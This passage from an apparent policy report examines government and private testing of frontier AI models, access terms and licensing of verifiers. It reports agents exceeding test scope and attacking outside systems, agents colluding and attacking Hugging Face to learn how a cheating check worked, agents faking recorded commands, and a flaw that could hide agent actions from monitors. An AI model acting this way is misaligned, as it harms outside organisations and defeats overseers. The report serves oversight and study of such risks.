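OpenAI had reached a more favorable conclusion, reporting in its safety documentation that Astra stays within its authorized scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior.

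Both results may be correct, because a difficult hacking exercise gives a model far more reason to attack a stranger's software than most coding tasks do. OpenAI's filters would also normally block the attacks. But someone who read only OpenAI's documentation would have expected Astra to overstep less than its predecessor everywhere, and the institute found a setting in which it overstepped far more. This is probably the best argument for a public tester. UK AISI had privileged access, chose its own tasks and published a result unfavorable to OpenAI. It published on September 28, however, after Astra's release, so early customers had to rely on OpenAI's account.

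UK AISI disclosed an important weakness in this finding. Astra may have detected signs that it was in a simulation and behaved differently because of them. It also often asked for permission before an attack, and it sometimes treated the automated reply, which told it to use its judgment, as approval. A stricter reply might well have lowered the 29.2 percent. A certifier would have to choose the reply before the test, just as Northfield should have decided in advance how to count stolen flags.

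In December the institute reported on tests against a network with real defenses, addressing a gap it had admitted in April. The security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defense body, helped review its design. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The network still had no human defenders, and a mistake in its router gave the models an easier start than the designers intended. The NCSC advised British organizations to revisit their risk assessments but warned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organization.

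Government tests can also cause the kind of problems they are meant to detect. In July 2026, UK AISI's cyber tests led to unsanctioned actions by AI agents against real people and organizations online. The institute said it intended to have METR review what happened.

### CAISI

CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed it and changed its mandate. It is developers' main government contact for voluntary testing, and it evaluates national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also assesses foreign models and is supposed to protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation. That last task is hard to reconcile with certification, because a certifier shouldn't also advocate for some of the companies it examines.

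OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 that gave the institute access to major models before and after release. Later that year it tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 jointly with its British counterpart. The agreements are voluntary, so a developer can withdraw without breaking any law. CAISI's position is also insecure, because a commerce secretary can reshape the center again until Congress formally authorizes it. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, describes a bipartisan House draft that would do so and give the center $100 million a year.

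In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on voluntary government reviews of the most capable models. His administration had opposed any new federal AI regulator less than three months earlier, and Zweifel-Keegan sees the order as a turn toward oversight, at least on national security. It is reasonable to keep the order's benchmark classified, since hacking tasks can amount to instructions for an attack. Withholding documents about the testing framework is harder to justify, because without them outsiders can't easily check whether officials treat every developer alike.

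The reported request to keep models from British testers also shows that developers may have little real choice about "voluntary" requests. A developer that sells to the US government or fears its regulation has good reason to comply even when a request has no legal force.

CAISI's evaluations of the Chinese developer DeepSeek are a useful test of the center's impartiality, because the US government has an interest in American models winning. In September 2025 the center compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and found DeepSeek behind in performance, cost and security. When testers used a common technique for evading safety rules, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that relying on foreign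 AI was dangerous.

The measurements are more reliable than the press release. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so any well-equipped laboratory can run the same models and dispute the figures. Evidence from the UK AI Security Institute also supports the findings on capability. The institute reported in July 2026 that DeepSeek V4-Pro and another open model, GLM-5.2, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Britain has less at stake in the contest than the US, although Google DeepMind is based in London.

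Bias can more easily enter through the choice of tests. CAISI measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. That is a fair test for an American buyer to want, but a Chinese model is much more likely to do badly on it. An impartial certifier would also test whether American models repeat the US government's claims. It would fix the list of tests before seeing any results, apply it to every model, and announce the results without involving a minister.

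### The European Commission

The European Commission has the legal power that the other two lack. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer, and it can evaluate the model if those documents are not enough to judge compliance or if it is investigating a risk of large-scale harm in the EU. Article 92 lets it require access through the ordinary programming interface or by deeper technical means, including source code. It can then order the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If a developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

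If Northfield sold N4 in Europe, the Commission could therefore demand the run records, find the 16 stolen flags and rerun the tasks. It can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model on its behalf, so it would not need enough experts on staff.

It can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who started in June 2026. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) explains that the panel can issue a "qualified alert" when a model presents a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, which allows the Commission to use its investigative powers. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. Scientists can therefore formally raise a concern that officials would rather leave alone, though the Commission still decides what to do about it.

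At least 80 percent of the panel must come from the EU or the other countries of the European Economic Area and the European Free Trade Association, with no more than three members from any one country. That leaves at most 12 seats for experts from elsewhere, including the US and the UK, where many frontier evaluators work. The rule keeps any one country from dominating the panel, but it also reduces the expertise available to it.

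Under the AI Act, the Commission does not certify these models. Developers can release a model without its approval, and the absence of an investigation does not mean that a model has passed a test. Most of the routine outside testing depends on the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily sign to show how they comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign it in 2025.

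Signatories agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their models that could pose systemic risks, with two exceptions. A developer does not need outside evaluators if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. It also does not need them if it searches early, for example with a public call, and finds nobody suitable, but it must then account for the added uncertainty when it assesses the risk.

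Each exception is understandable, but together they give developers a lot of room to avoid outside evaluation. Under the first, Northfield would be the first to judge whether N4 was as safe as its predecessor, which is what an outside evaluator would be there to check. Astra shows the danger, since OpenAI's tests indicated that it stayed within scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, while UK AISI found the opposite in its simulations. The second exception depends on the supply of evaluators, and with only a few dozen evaluation organizations in the world, a developer that offers poor terms or a tight schedule may easily find no evaluator. The Commission could reduce both problems by asking for the evidence behind each exemption and publishing how many it accepts.

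### What governments gain and what they risk

The clearest advantage of a public tester is security clearance. Testers can better judge whether N4 could help an attacker if they know how real attackers work and which weaknesses in power networks remain unrepaired. Intelligence agencies will share little of that with a private firm. The NCSC's part in UK AISI's hardened network shows how a government can combine such knowledge with model testing and turn the results into advice for defenders.

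Public testers also don't need developers' fees. They may still use developers' computing power, and The Next Web notes that the European rules leave open who pays for it. In the largest example so far, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. Routine tests appear to be much cheaper. At the median prices in UK AISI's figures, ten runs of each Astra model on the hardened network would cost about $6,000. Even $400,000 is a small sum for a government, so a public tester has little excuse for accepting free credits from a company it is investigating.

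Public funding brings political direction, which can take forms other than pressure to falsify a score. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a press release from December 2026, says that the Prime Minister had asked UK AISI to publish a letter on growing risks that same afternoon. This request favored openness, but a prime minister could presumably also ask for a delay. British ministers want AI companies to invest in the country, which could give them a reason to do so. Fixed release dates, like those that protect official statistics, would help, as would a law that prevents ministers from dismissing the institute's head over a finding.

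A public tester can also become too close to the companies even if it takes no money from them. UK AISI recruited leaders from DeepMind in its first months, and it now has research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The institute also looks for weaknesses in developers' safeguards and helps fix them. That work probably does more for public safety than any certificate would, but under the rule against self-review, the institute would have to keep that work separate from certification or let somebody else certify.

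UK AISI's role may soon grow further. According to 10 Downing Street, it will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and the Prime Minister has offered the institute's independent evaluations to AI companies. The institute would then both write the standard and test against it. If it also issued the certificates, nobody outside it could notice that the standard was too easy or the test badly designed.

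Staffing limits how much governments can test and certify. UK AISI's technical team had just over 30 researchers in May 2024. It has grown since, but the estimate of hundreds of staff assumes that a public body does only the critical tests. Certifying every benchmark score and company policy as well would take far more people, and would divert staff from testing for dangerous abilities that few others can examine.

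Government testing therefore has much stronger support than government certification. Regulators and customers can act on a bounded finding, such as Astra's 29.2 percent, and it remains open to challenge. A government that declared N4 safe would share the blame if N4 later caused harm, so it would have a reason to play down early signs of trouble. Customers might also stop checking for themselves, as investors did with officially recognized credit ratings. The Commission can restrict a model without having to approve any.

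### Recognition across borders

If every country tested every model, developers would face dozens of versions of the same test and there would never be enough testers. Other industries deal with this through recognition, in which one country accepts another's certificate without repeating the work. Aviation regulators, for example, have bilateral agreements about accepting each other's approvals.

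National AI institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue drafting best practice for evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute also agreed with its Australian counterpart in May to share research findings, and it assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI. The public descriptions of these arrangements mention shared methods and joint tests, but no duty to accept another institute's findings.

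Governments could accept each other's measurements more easily than each other's decisions. Finland could accept a British finding that N4 solves 22 percent of a set of hacking tasks, provided it knew the version, the harness and how the testers treated the stolen flags. It would not have to accept a British judgment that 22 percent is safe enough, because Finland may have weaker defenses or tolerate less risk. If governments shared measurements but set their own thresholds, they would avoid most of the duplicated work and still make the political choice themselves.

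Nearly 30 countries supported a 2026 joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations, according to Finland's foreign ministry. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports this figure and a suggestion from David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, that mid-sized countries and California could pool their economic influence over the largest developers. The statement is not binding, but developers would find it harder to refuse an evaluation if 30 countries asked for it than if one did.

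Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told the same outlet that an international framework will be very hard to create before the US has its own. The September dispute over British access supports his view, since most leading developers are American and their government can apparently decide who else may test their models. The US government can't control who tests models whose weights anyone can download, so the 30 countries could start with open models such as DeepSeek's. Several institutes could test the same version separately and check how closely their results agree before asking anyone to rely on them.

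## Can evaluators who depend on developers for access be independent?

UK AISI has public funding and government backing, but it still has to ask developers for access to their models. Private evaluators also have to ask, and they have much less leverage. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

### Who the private evaluators are

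METR is a nonprofit with fewer than 50 full-time staff. In August, METR announced about $71 million in commitments raised over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024 (CNBC, 2026). It takes no payment for its evaluations, but its *Featured Research* acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, which means free use of their models.

Transluce is also a nonprofit. Apollo Research specializes in scheming, in which a model knowingly deceives people while hiding its abilities and intentions. Apollo also advertises a product, Watcher, and would have a conflict of interest if it assessed a developer that was also a customer.

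The others are businesses. Vals AI, which builds benchmarks of industry-specific tasks, raised $40 million in August and grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year. Irregular tests models' hacking abilities for developers. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi repeats a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

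An evaluator's legal form is a poor guide to how much it depends on developers. Vals AI can do much of its work without a developer's permission because it can run its benchmarks on models that anyone can buy. METR has no shareholders and charges no fees, but it needs permission to study a model before release or inside the developer's company. METR said in one report that its work with unreleased models and its free computing give it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. It also disclosed that it shares a research center with some developers' staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with AI company employees.

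Some critics also suspect evaluators of exaggerating danger. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and in which many people worry about an AI catastrophe. An evaluator who wants a developer to grant access again might instead play down a danger. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out, so a certifier would have to disclose both.

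Developers also control how much time evaluators get. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects examples from published reports. METR had two weeks with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and did most of its work on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week. UK AISI got an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch, so a government body does not necessarily get more time.

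An evaluator can always refuse to give an opinion. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that Apollo declined to provide any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic released the model anyway, as it was free to do. Under a certification scheme, this refusal would have left the model without a certificate.

### METR inside the Hugging Face investigation

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best-documented test of how independent an evaluator can be when it depends on a developer for access. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents must break into software through a specified weakness. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but many found a way to communicate and attacked Hugging Face's systems. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*,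 OpenAI did not realize its agents were responsible until at least a week after they first misbehaved. OpenAI then announced it would work with METR on an outside assessment.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt was on contract from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI. The three agreed with OpenAI on seven questions that covered, among other things, which models took part, what the agents did and why, and whether the agents hid it. Six of the questions resembled ones METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh and chose the dates the investigation would cover.

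The agreement did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how the behavior arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether OpenAI's investigation was sound. A regulator would probably have examined some of these questions first.

Within these limits, access was good and improved over time. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the team back twice, for six days in total. For the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts (records of an agent's actions and reasoning), which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. When the team noted how incomplete this set was, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The team also received the board's contents and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

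To check how complete the records were, they then drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched their transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They estimated that they had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. A sample of 100 leaves some room for error. If they traced 91 of the messages, for example, a 95 percent interval would run from about 84 to 95 percent. Any certifier that gets its records from the developer could do the same check with little effort.

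Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, because they feared it would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never switched on such a check. These findings corrected the accepted explanation, reported in The Decoder and based on Hugging Face's own analysis, that the agents were trying to steal test solutions. They had already worked out how to generate the "flags" for their tasks within hours of setting up the board, days before the attack.

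Learning this required access to the agents' private reasoning, which OpenAI normally keeps secret, so nobody could have learned it from the public version of a model. The finding matters for prevention because locking up the answer keys more carefully would have done little to stop agents that could already generate the answers.

### The free credits and the borrowed model

OpenAI's gift of about $400,000 in free computing has attracted a lot of criticism. It equals about 0.6 percent of the $71 million that METR had just raised, and METR could not have spent it on salaries. METR could have paid the bill itself, which would have looked better. But OpenAI also raised the limit on how fast the team could use its model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, and turned off the safety filters that had blocked some of the work. METR would have needed OpenAI's permission for both changes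 even with independent funding.

The choice of model is a more serious problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so three people could read only a small share of them in six days. They gave most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had powered about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The Next Web observed that OpenAI supplied the tool, the subject and the funding for the investigation.

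The analysis agents made ordinary mistakes, such as overlooking a large part of the data for a draft chart. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-looking description. The first analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested the first had been too harsh, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the move. The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they could not rule it out and doubted they would have noticed.

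A model from another company would have been a useful check, but OpenAI would probably have refused to send its transcripts to a competitor. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's premises would avoid that problem. Even a weaker one could reread a random sample of transcripts and show where the two models' results differed.

### What METR could not verify or publish

The investigators could not run the main model behind the attack, an unreleased research model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. They had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to ask for each set of data. They relied on OpenAI's statement that the transcripts were unredacted, though they saw no sign that OpenAI had removed anything. They found that the agents had faked some of the recorded commands in an estimated 7 percent or more of the transcripts. These fakes were small, obvious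 experiments, but the investigators could not rule out larger changes they had missed. They did not see OpenAI's report on the incident before its publication and did not check its claims. After July 13, the last day the investigation covered, agents broke further into OpenAI's systems and might have altered records there.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version. METR's one protection was a statement at the top of the report on whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an explanation in the text. METR had included the same kind of statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to internal models.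 Readers can learn from such a statement that nothing important is missing without seeing any secrets, but it only works if the evaluator is also allowed to say that something is missing.

In a footnote to the report, Wijk and colleagues write that METR's work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These considerations affected their judgment as they drafted, edited and redacted the report, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

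This is good evidence of soft pressure, because METR felt the pressure itself and is slightly embarrassed by admitting it. OpenAI did not have to threaten anyone or ask for a kinder report for METR to feel it. The motive behind the pressure was also respectable, since METR wants future incidents investigated. METR refused payment, but that did not reduce the pressure.

### The case for getting close

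Another project in the same weeks is the strongest argument for accepting such conditions. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research each placed a researcher inside OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its AI agents. They worked under escort, on OpenAI's devices, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its working safeguards.

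An outside tester could have run OpenAI's public models for a year without finding these faults. But OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators had not verified the patches, and they could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted, which was worse than the terms of METR's Hugging Face report. The project may well have made OpenAI safer, but it gave outsiders little evidence to judge that by.

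That is acceptable for a consultant, but a certifier needs to tell the public at least what it examined, whether it found serious faults, and whether someone independent has confirmed the repairs.

### The September pledges and the October dismissals

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same on September 12 and spoke of "employee-like access". This was a large promise, because an ordinary safety researcher at a developer can read internal discussions, follow up a rumor and ask a colleague on another team what went wrong, without anyone agreeing on a list of questions first.

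Anthropic's first embedded evaluators, from Accenture's AI business Faculty, will test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Anthropic concedes that there is no settled way to fund such work and says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies, so a critical report could cost Accenture more than the evaluation fee. NPR noted that neither company's press release addressed this relationship. Anthropic has also been discussing partial versions of the arrangement with METR and other nonprofits, which would use their own money.

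The White House accord of September 29 added political weight but few obligations. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed it. President Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", but in practice nobody can enforce it. Companies that promise to work with an outside evaluator under the accord can choose almost anyone for the job and have them examine almost anything.

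In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety. The company said they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the people investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disputed their account and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

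Both accounts could be partly true, since one message to an evaluator could break a confidentiality rule and also help the evaluator find a fault. Outsiders can't judge the accounts without seeing the messages and the rules. The dismissals can do harm even if OpenAI was within its rights. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. An embedded evaluator learns much less from frightened employees. A developer could reduce the fear by agreeing with the evaluator in advance on a written rule that states what employees may tell assessors without risking their jobs.

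### OpenAI's November agreements

On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table combines terms reported by thezvi, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

| Assessor | Scope | Access | Publication |
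|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months; whether training, testing or internal use shows models working against OpenAI's controls, and whether monitors would detect it | Selected models and intermediate versions, relevant code, training data and records, for agreed questions and periods; staff whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
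| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study, of monitoring, still under discussion | Versions of the model from that run, records of its training and tests, and monitoring records; METR sets its own priorities within the run | May publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | Six weeks on the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests; an eight-week follow-up planned for early 2027 | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, approved researchers | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
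| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs, and improving alignment | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will publish some |

Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than to assessment. It may be valuable, but under the rule against self-review, Goodfire should not later certify the models it helped improve.

The other three agreements have some good terms. METR can decide what to look for in the training run and change its tests as it learns more. Transluce's follow-up should cover how test results influence the decision to release a model, which is what Northfield's customers would most want to know about N4. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and list the questions it couldn't assess. Apollo can also suggest employees to interview, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers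 to assess AI safety*.

None of this amounts to employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's task is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed in October. According to thezvi, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is central to an auditor's job. Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly walking back.

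OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also has a legitimate interest in secrecy, because evaluators who work with several developers could reveal one company's methods to another.

Secrecy is a weaker justification for the rules on talking to employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

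Suppose Northfield had agreed the same terms with an assessor, and an engineer wanted to report that managers had raised the 20 percent threshold after seeing N4's score. The assessor would have to tell Northfield before hearing the details. If the engineer went ahead anyway, the assessor could publish the claim only with Northfield's confirmation or other evidence. If Northfield refused to confirm it, the assessor could say so, and readers might guess that something was wrong. But the engineer would probably have kept quiet once Northfield had been told. A confidential route to the assessor would fix this, provided the assessor still looked for documents before publishing an accusation.

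### When the tester makes the mistake

Independence does not help if the evaluator runs the test badly. ITPro reports that Irregular was the source of "misconfigurations" that led to incidents involving models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) describes one case, in which a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet and Anthropic's models broke into three outside companies. Nobody noticed the intrusions until months later, when Anthropic reviewed its records after OpenAI's announcement.

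Freedman and Hadfield, who campaign for government-licensed verifiers, use the case to argue against relying on companies to disclose their own failures. Their argument is fair, but the case is also a warning about verifiers, because licensing them or having them promise independence would not have disconnected the test environment. The developers share the responsibility, since they let their models run in a test that nobody was monitoring closely enough.

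Public testers can make similar mistakes. OpenAI describes a test in which the UK AISI gave agents live internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. The instructions named the systems that were off limits. The institute later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test's scope, two of them involving an OpenAI model.

Before approving a laboratory for hacking tests, an accreditation body could check for this kind of weakness by trying to reach the internet from inside the test environment and by staging a harmless escape to see how long the staff took to notice. It should also require the laboratory to report any real escape to someone other than its client.

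Running tests safely is only part of competence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity a month after the Hugging Face report, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" implies more than the science can yet support. Developers rarely make structured safety claims that an outsider could prove false. A model may also have learned to do well on alignment tests without becoming any safer. Cotra has had more inside access than almost any other outsider, so her doubts are a good reason to treat embedded evaluation as a way to gather evidence that others can then dispute.

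### How much the pressure matters

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful because they want developers to give them access again. Her account is second-hand and names nobody, but it agrees with METR's footnote. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, has a similar concern about fees and asks whether an auditor would lose business after an unfavorable report.

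So far, developers do not appear to have silenced evaluators. METR's report described hundreds of OpenAI's agents joining an attack they knew was outside their task. On September 30 the heads of METR and Apollo testified in the US Senate about dangerous AI agents. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) covered the Hugging Face attack and patterns across the industry. Hobbhahn (2026) warned in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* that abilities are improving faster than alignment. Seven weeks later OpenAI signed agreements with both organizations, so it evidently did not cut them off for speaking in public.

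This is only moderately reassuring, because it is hard to see whether evaluators softened findings or decided not to press certain questions. OpenAI also has more reason to tolerate criticism while Congress and the press are watching than it may have when they are paying less attention.

Soft pressure is most likely to affect emphasis and scope. An evaluator who hopes to return is unlikely to invent a number, because the developer's staff know the truth and some of them may leave and reveal it. It is much easier to choose a milder adjective, put a bad result on page 20 or accept a narrow question. Readers can therefore put a fair amount of trust in a specific finding in a METR report, such as the number of agents that joined the attack. They have less reason to trust the report's general tone, and no basis for inferring anything about matters that the agreement excluded.

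More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking developers to give several groups the same access their own safety employees have, and to leave evaluators full editorial control. Several groups would help most if they all saw the same records. Each of OpenAI's four assessors covers a different subject, so if one is too lenient, the others may never find out.

Evaluators would also have less to fear if they had a legal right to access. Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, reports that an expert panel in California has recommended mandatory testing by independent auditors. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that companies tend to do the minimum when the law requires an assessment, which can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. His warning is plausible,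 given how much METR learned from researchers who chose to help. A law could still guarantee basic records, enough time and the right to publish, and developers could offer more. An evaluator who lost the developer's goodwill would then lose the extra help but could still finish the investigation.

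## How would government-licensed private verifiers work?

METR and Apollo Research can study an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access. A government could instead license private evaluators and require developers to give one of them access. The evaluator would have a legal right to the developer's records, and officials could revoke its license for poor work. In 2026, California and Congress considered versions of this idea that kept different parts of it.

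### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call this arrangement a "regulatory market". The government sets the outcome it wants and leaves the methods to private verifiers. It licenses verifiers that can show their methods achieve the outcome and requires every company in the industry to buy oversight from one of them. Companies choose their own verifier, so verifiers compete on price, speed and quality. Officials monitor the results and withdraw the license of any verifier whose clients don't achieve the required outcome.

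Suppose the government decided that no model on general release may give a lone attacker a realistic chance of shutting down a power network. One verifier might test N4 on hacking tasks before release. Another might monitor how customers use N4 and require Northfield to cut off suspicious customers. Northfield could hire either. If officials later found that the second method had failed to stop attackers, the verifier using it would lose its license and Northfield would have to hire another.

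Licensing private verifiers spares officials from judging every model, because they need to judge only a handful of verifiers. Private firms can also pay staff more than a government does, and they can change a test without waiting for a new law.

Officials can punish bad results only if they can observe them, and catastrophes are rare. Suppose each client of a careful verifier has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and each client of a careless one has a 1 percent chance. If each verifier has four clients, the chance of getting through five years without a catastrophe is 98 percent (0.999²⁰) for the careful verifier and 82 percent (0.99²⁰) for the careless one. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is careful. Officials would have to judge verifiers by something more frequent, such as faults that one verifier missed and a second one found.

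The nonprofit Fathom has helped turn the idea into legislation. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July hearing, lists Fathom as the sponsor of the state's bill on independent verification organizations (IVOs). In California, a bill's sponsor is the outside group that promotes it.

### SB 813 and its voluntary credential

SB 813 started out close to a regulatory market. In an early version, included in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state Attorney General would have approved private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify AI models and decertify those that stopped meeting the requirements. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. By July, the bill included a state commission that would write two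 tiers of standards, one for legal compliance and one for best practice.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much more modest law on September 9. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which has no commission, no certificates for models and no presumption of reasonable care. The law requires the state's Government Operations Agency to designate auditors as IVOs if they have shown expertise in assessing AI systems' risks and choosing the metrics and methods for doing so. An applicant must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use.

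The agency has to write the detailed criteria, but the law lists the minimum criteria to consider. An IVO should have staff with enough technical expertise and should manage its conflicts of interest. It should not depend on the assessed company for its operations or management, and the company should have no control over its conclusions. It may charge the company a reasonable market rate, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result.

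The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation over failure to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, lapses in cybersecurity, and any conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. These grounds all concern how the IVO behaves, not whether the models it assessed turned out to be safe, which is the ground that matters most in a regulatory market.

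SB 813 also leaves out the other two essential parts. It sets no safety outcome, and it explicitly does not require anyone to hire an IVO to develop or sell an AI system in California. The state accredits certifiers without specifying what they should certify. Its list of certifiers is still useful, because a customer who wants N4 assessed could choose one from it, but Northfield could ignore the list.

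The law gives developers one possible reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system under a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the exact meaning is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also hurt the developer. If Northfield's auditor had warned about a weakness in N4 and Northfield did nothing, the audit would be among the best evidence against it. A developer that fears this may choose not to be audited.

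This clause is a clear improvement on the presumption in the early version. That presumption would have made a lenient certificate valuable in court, so developers would have had a reason to look for lenient certifiers. Now a judge or jury can consider how good the audit was.

Each IVO must submit an annual report to the agency and the legislature describing its own methods, governance and sources of funding. The law does not require IVOs to include their findings, so legislators will not learn from these reports how often IVOs find problems.

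### AB 1405 and the auditor registry

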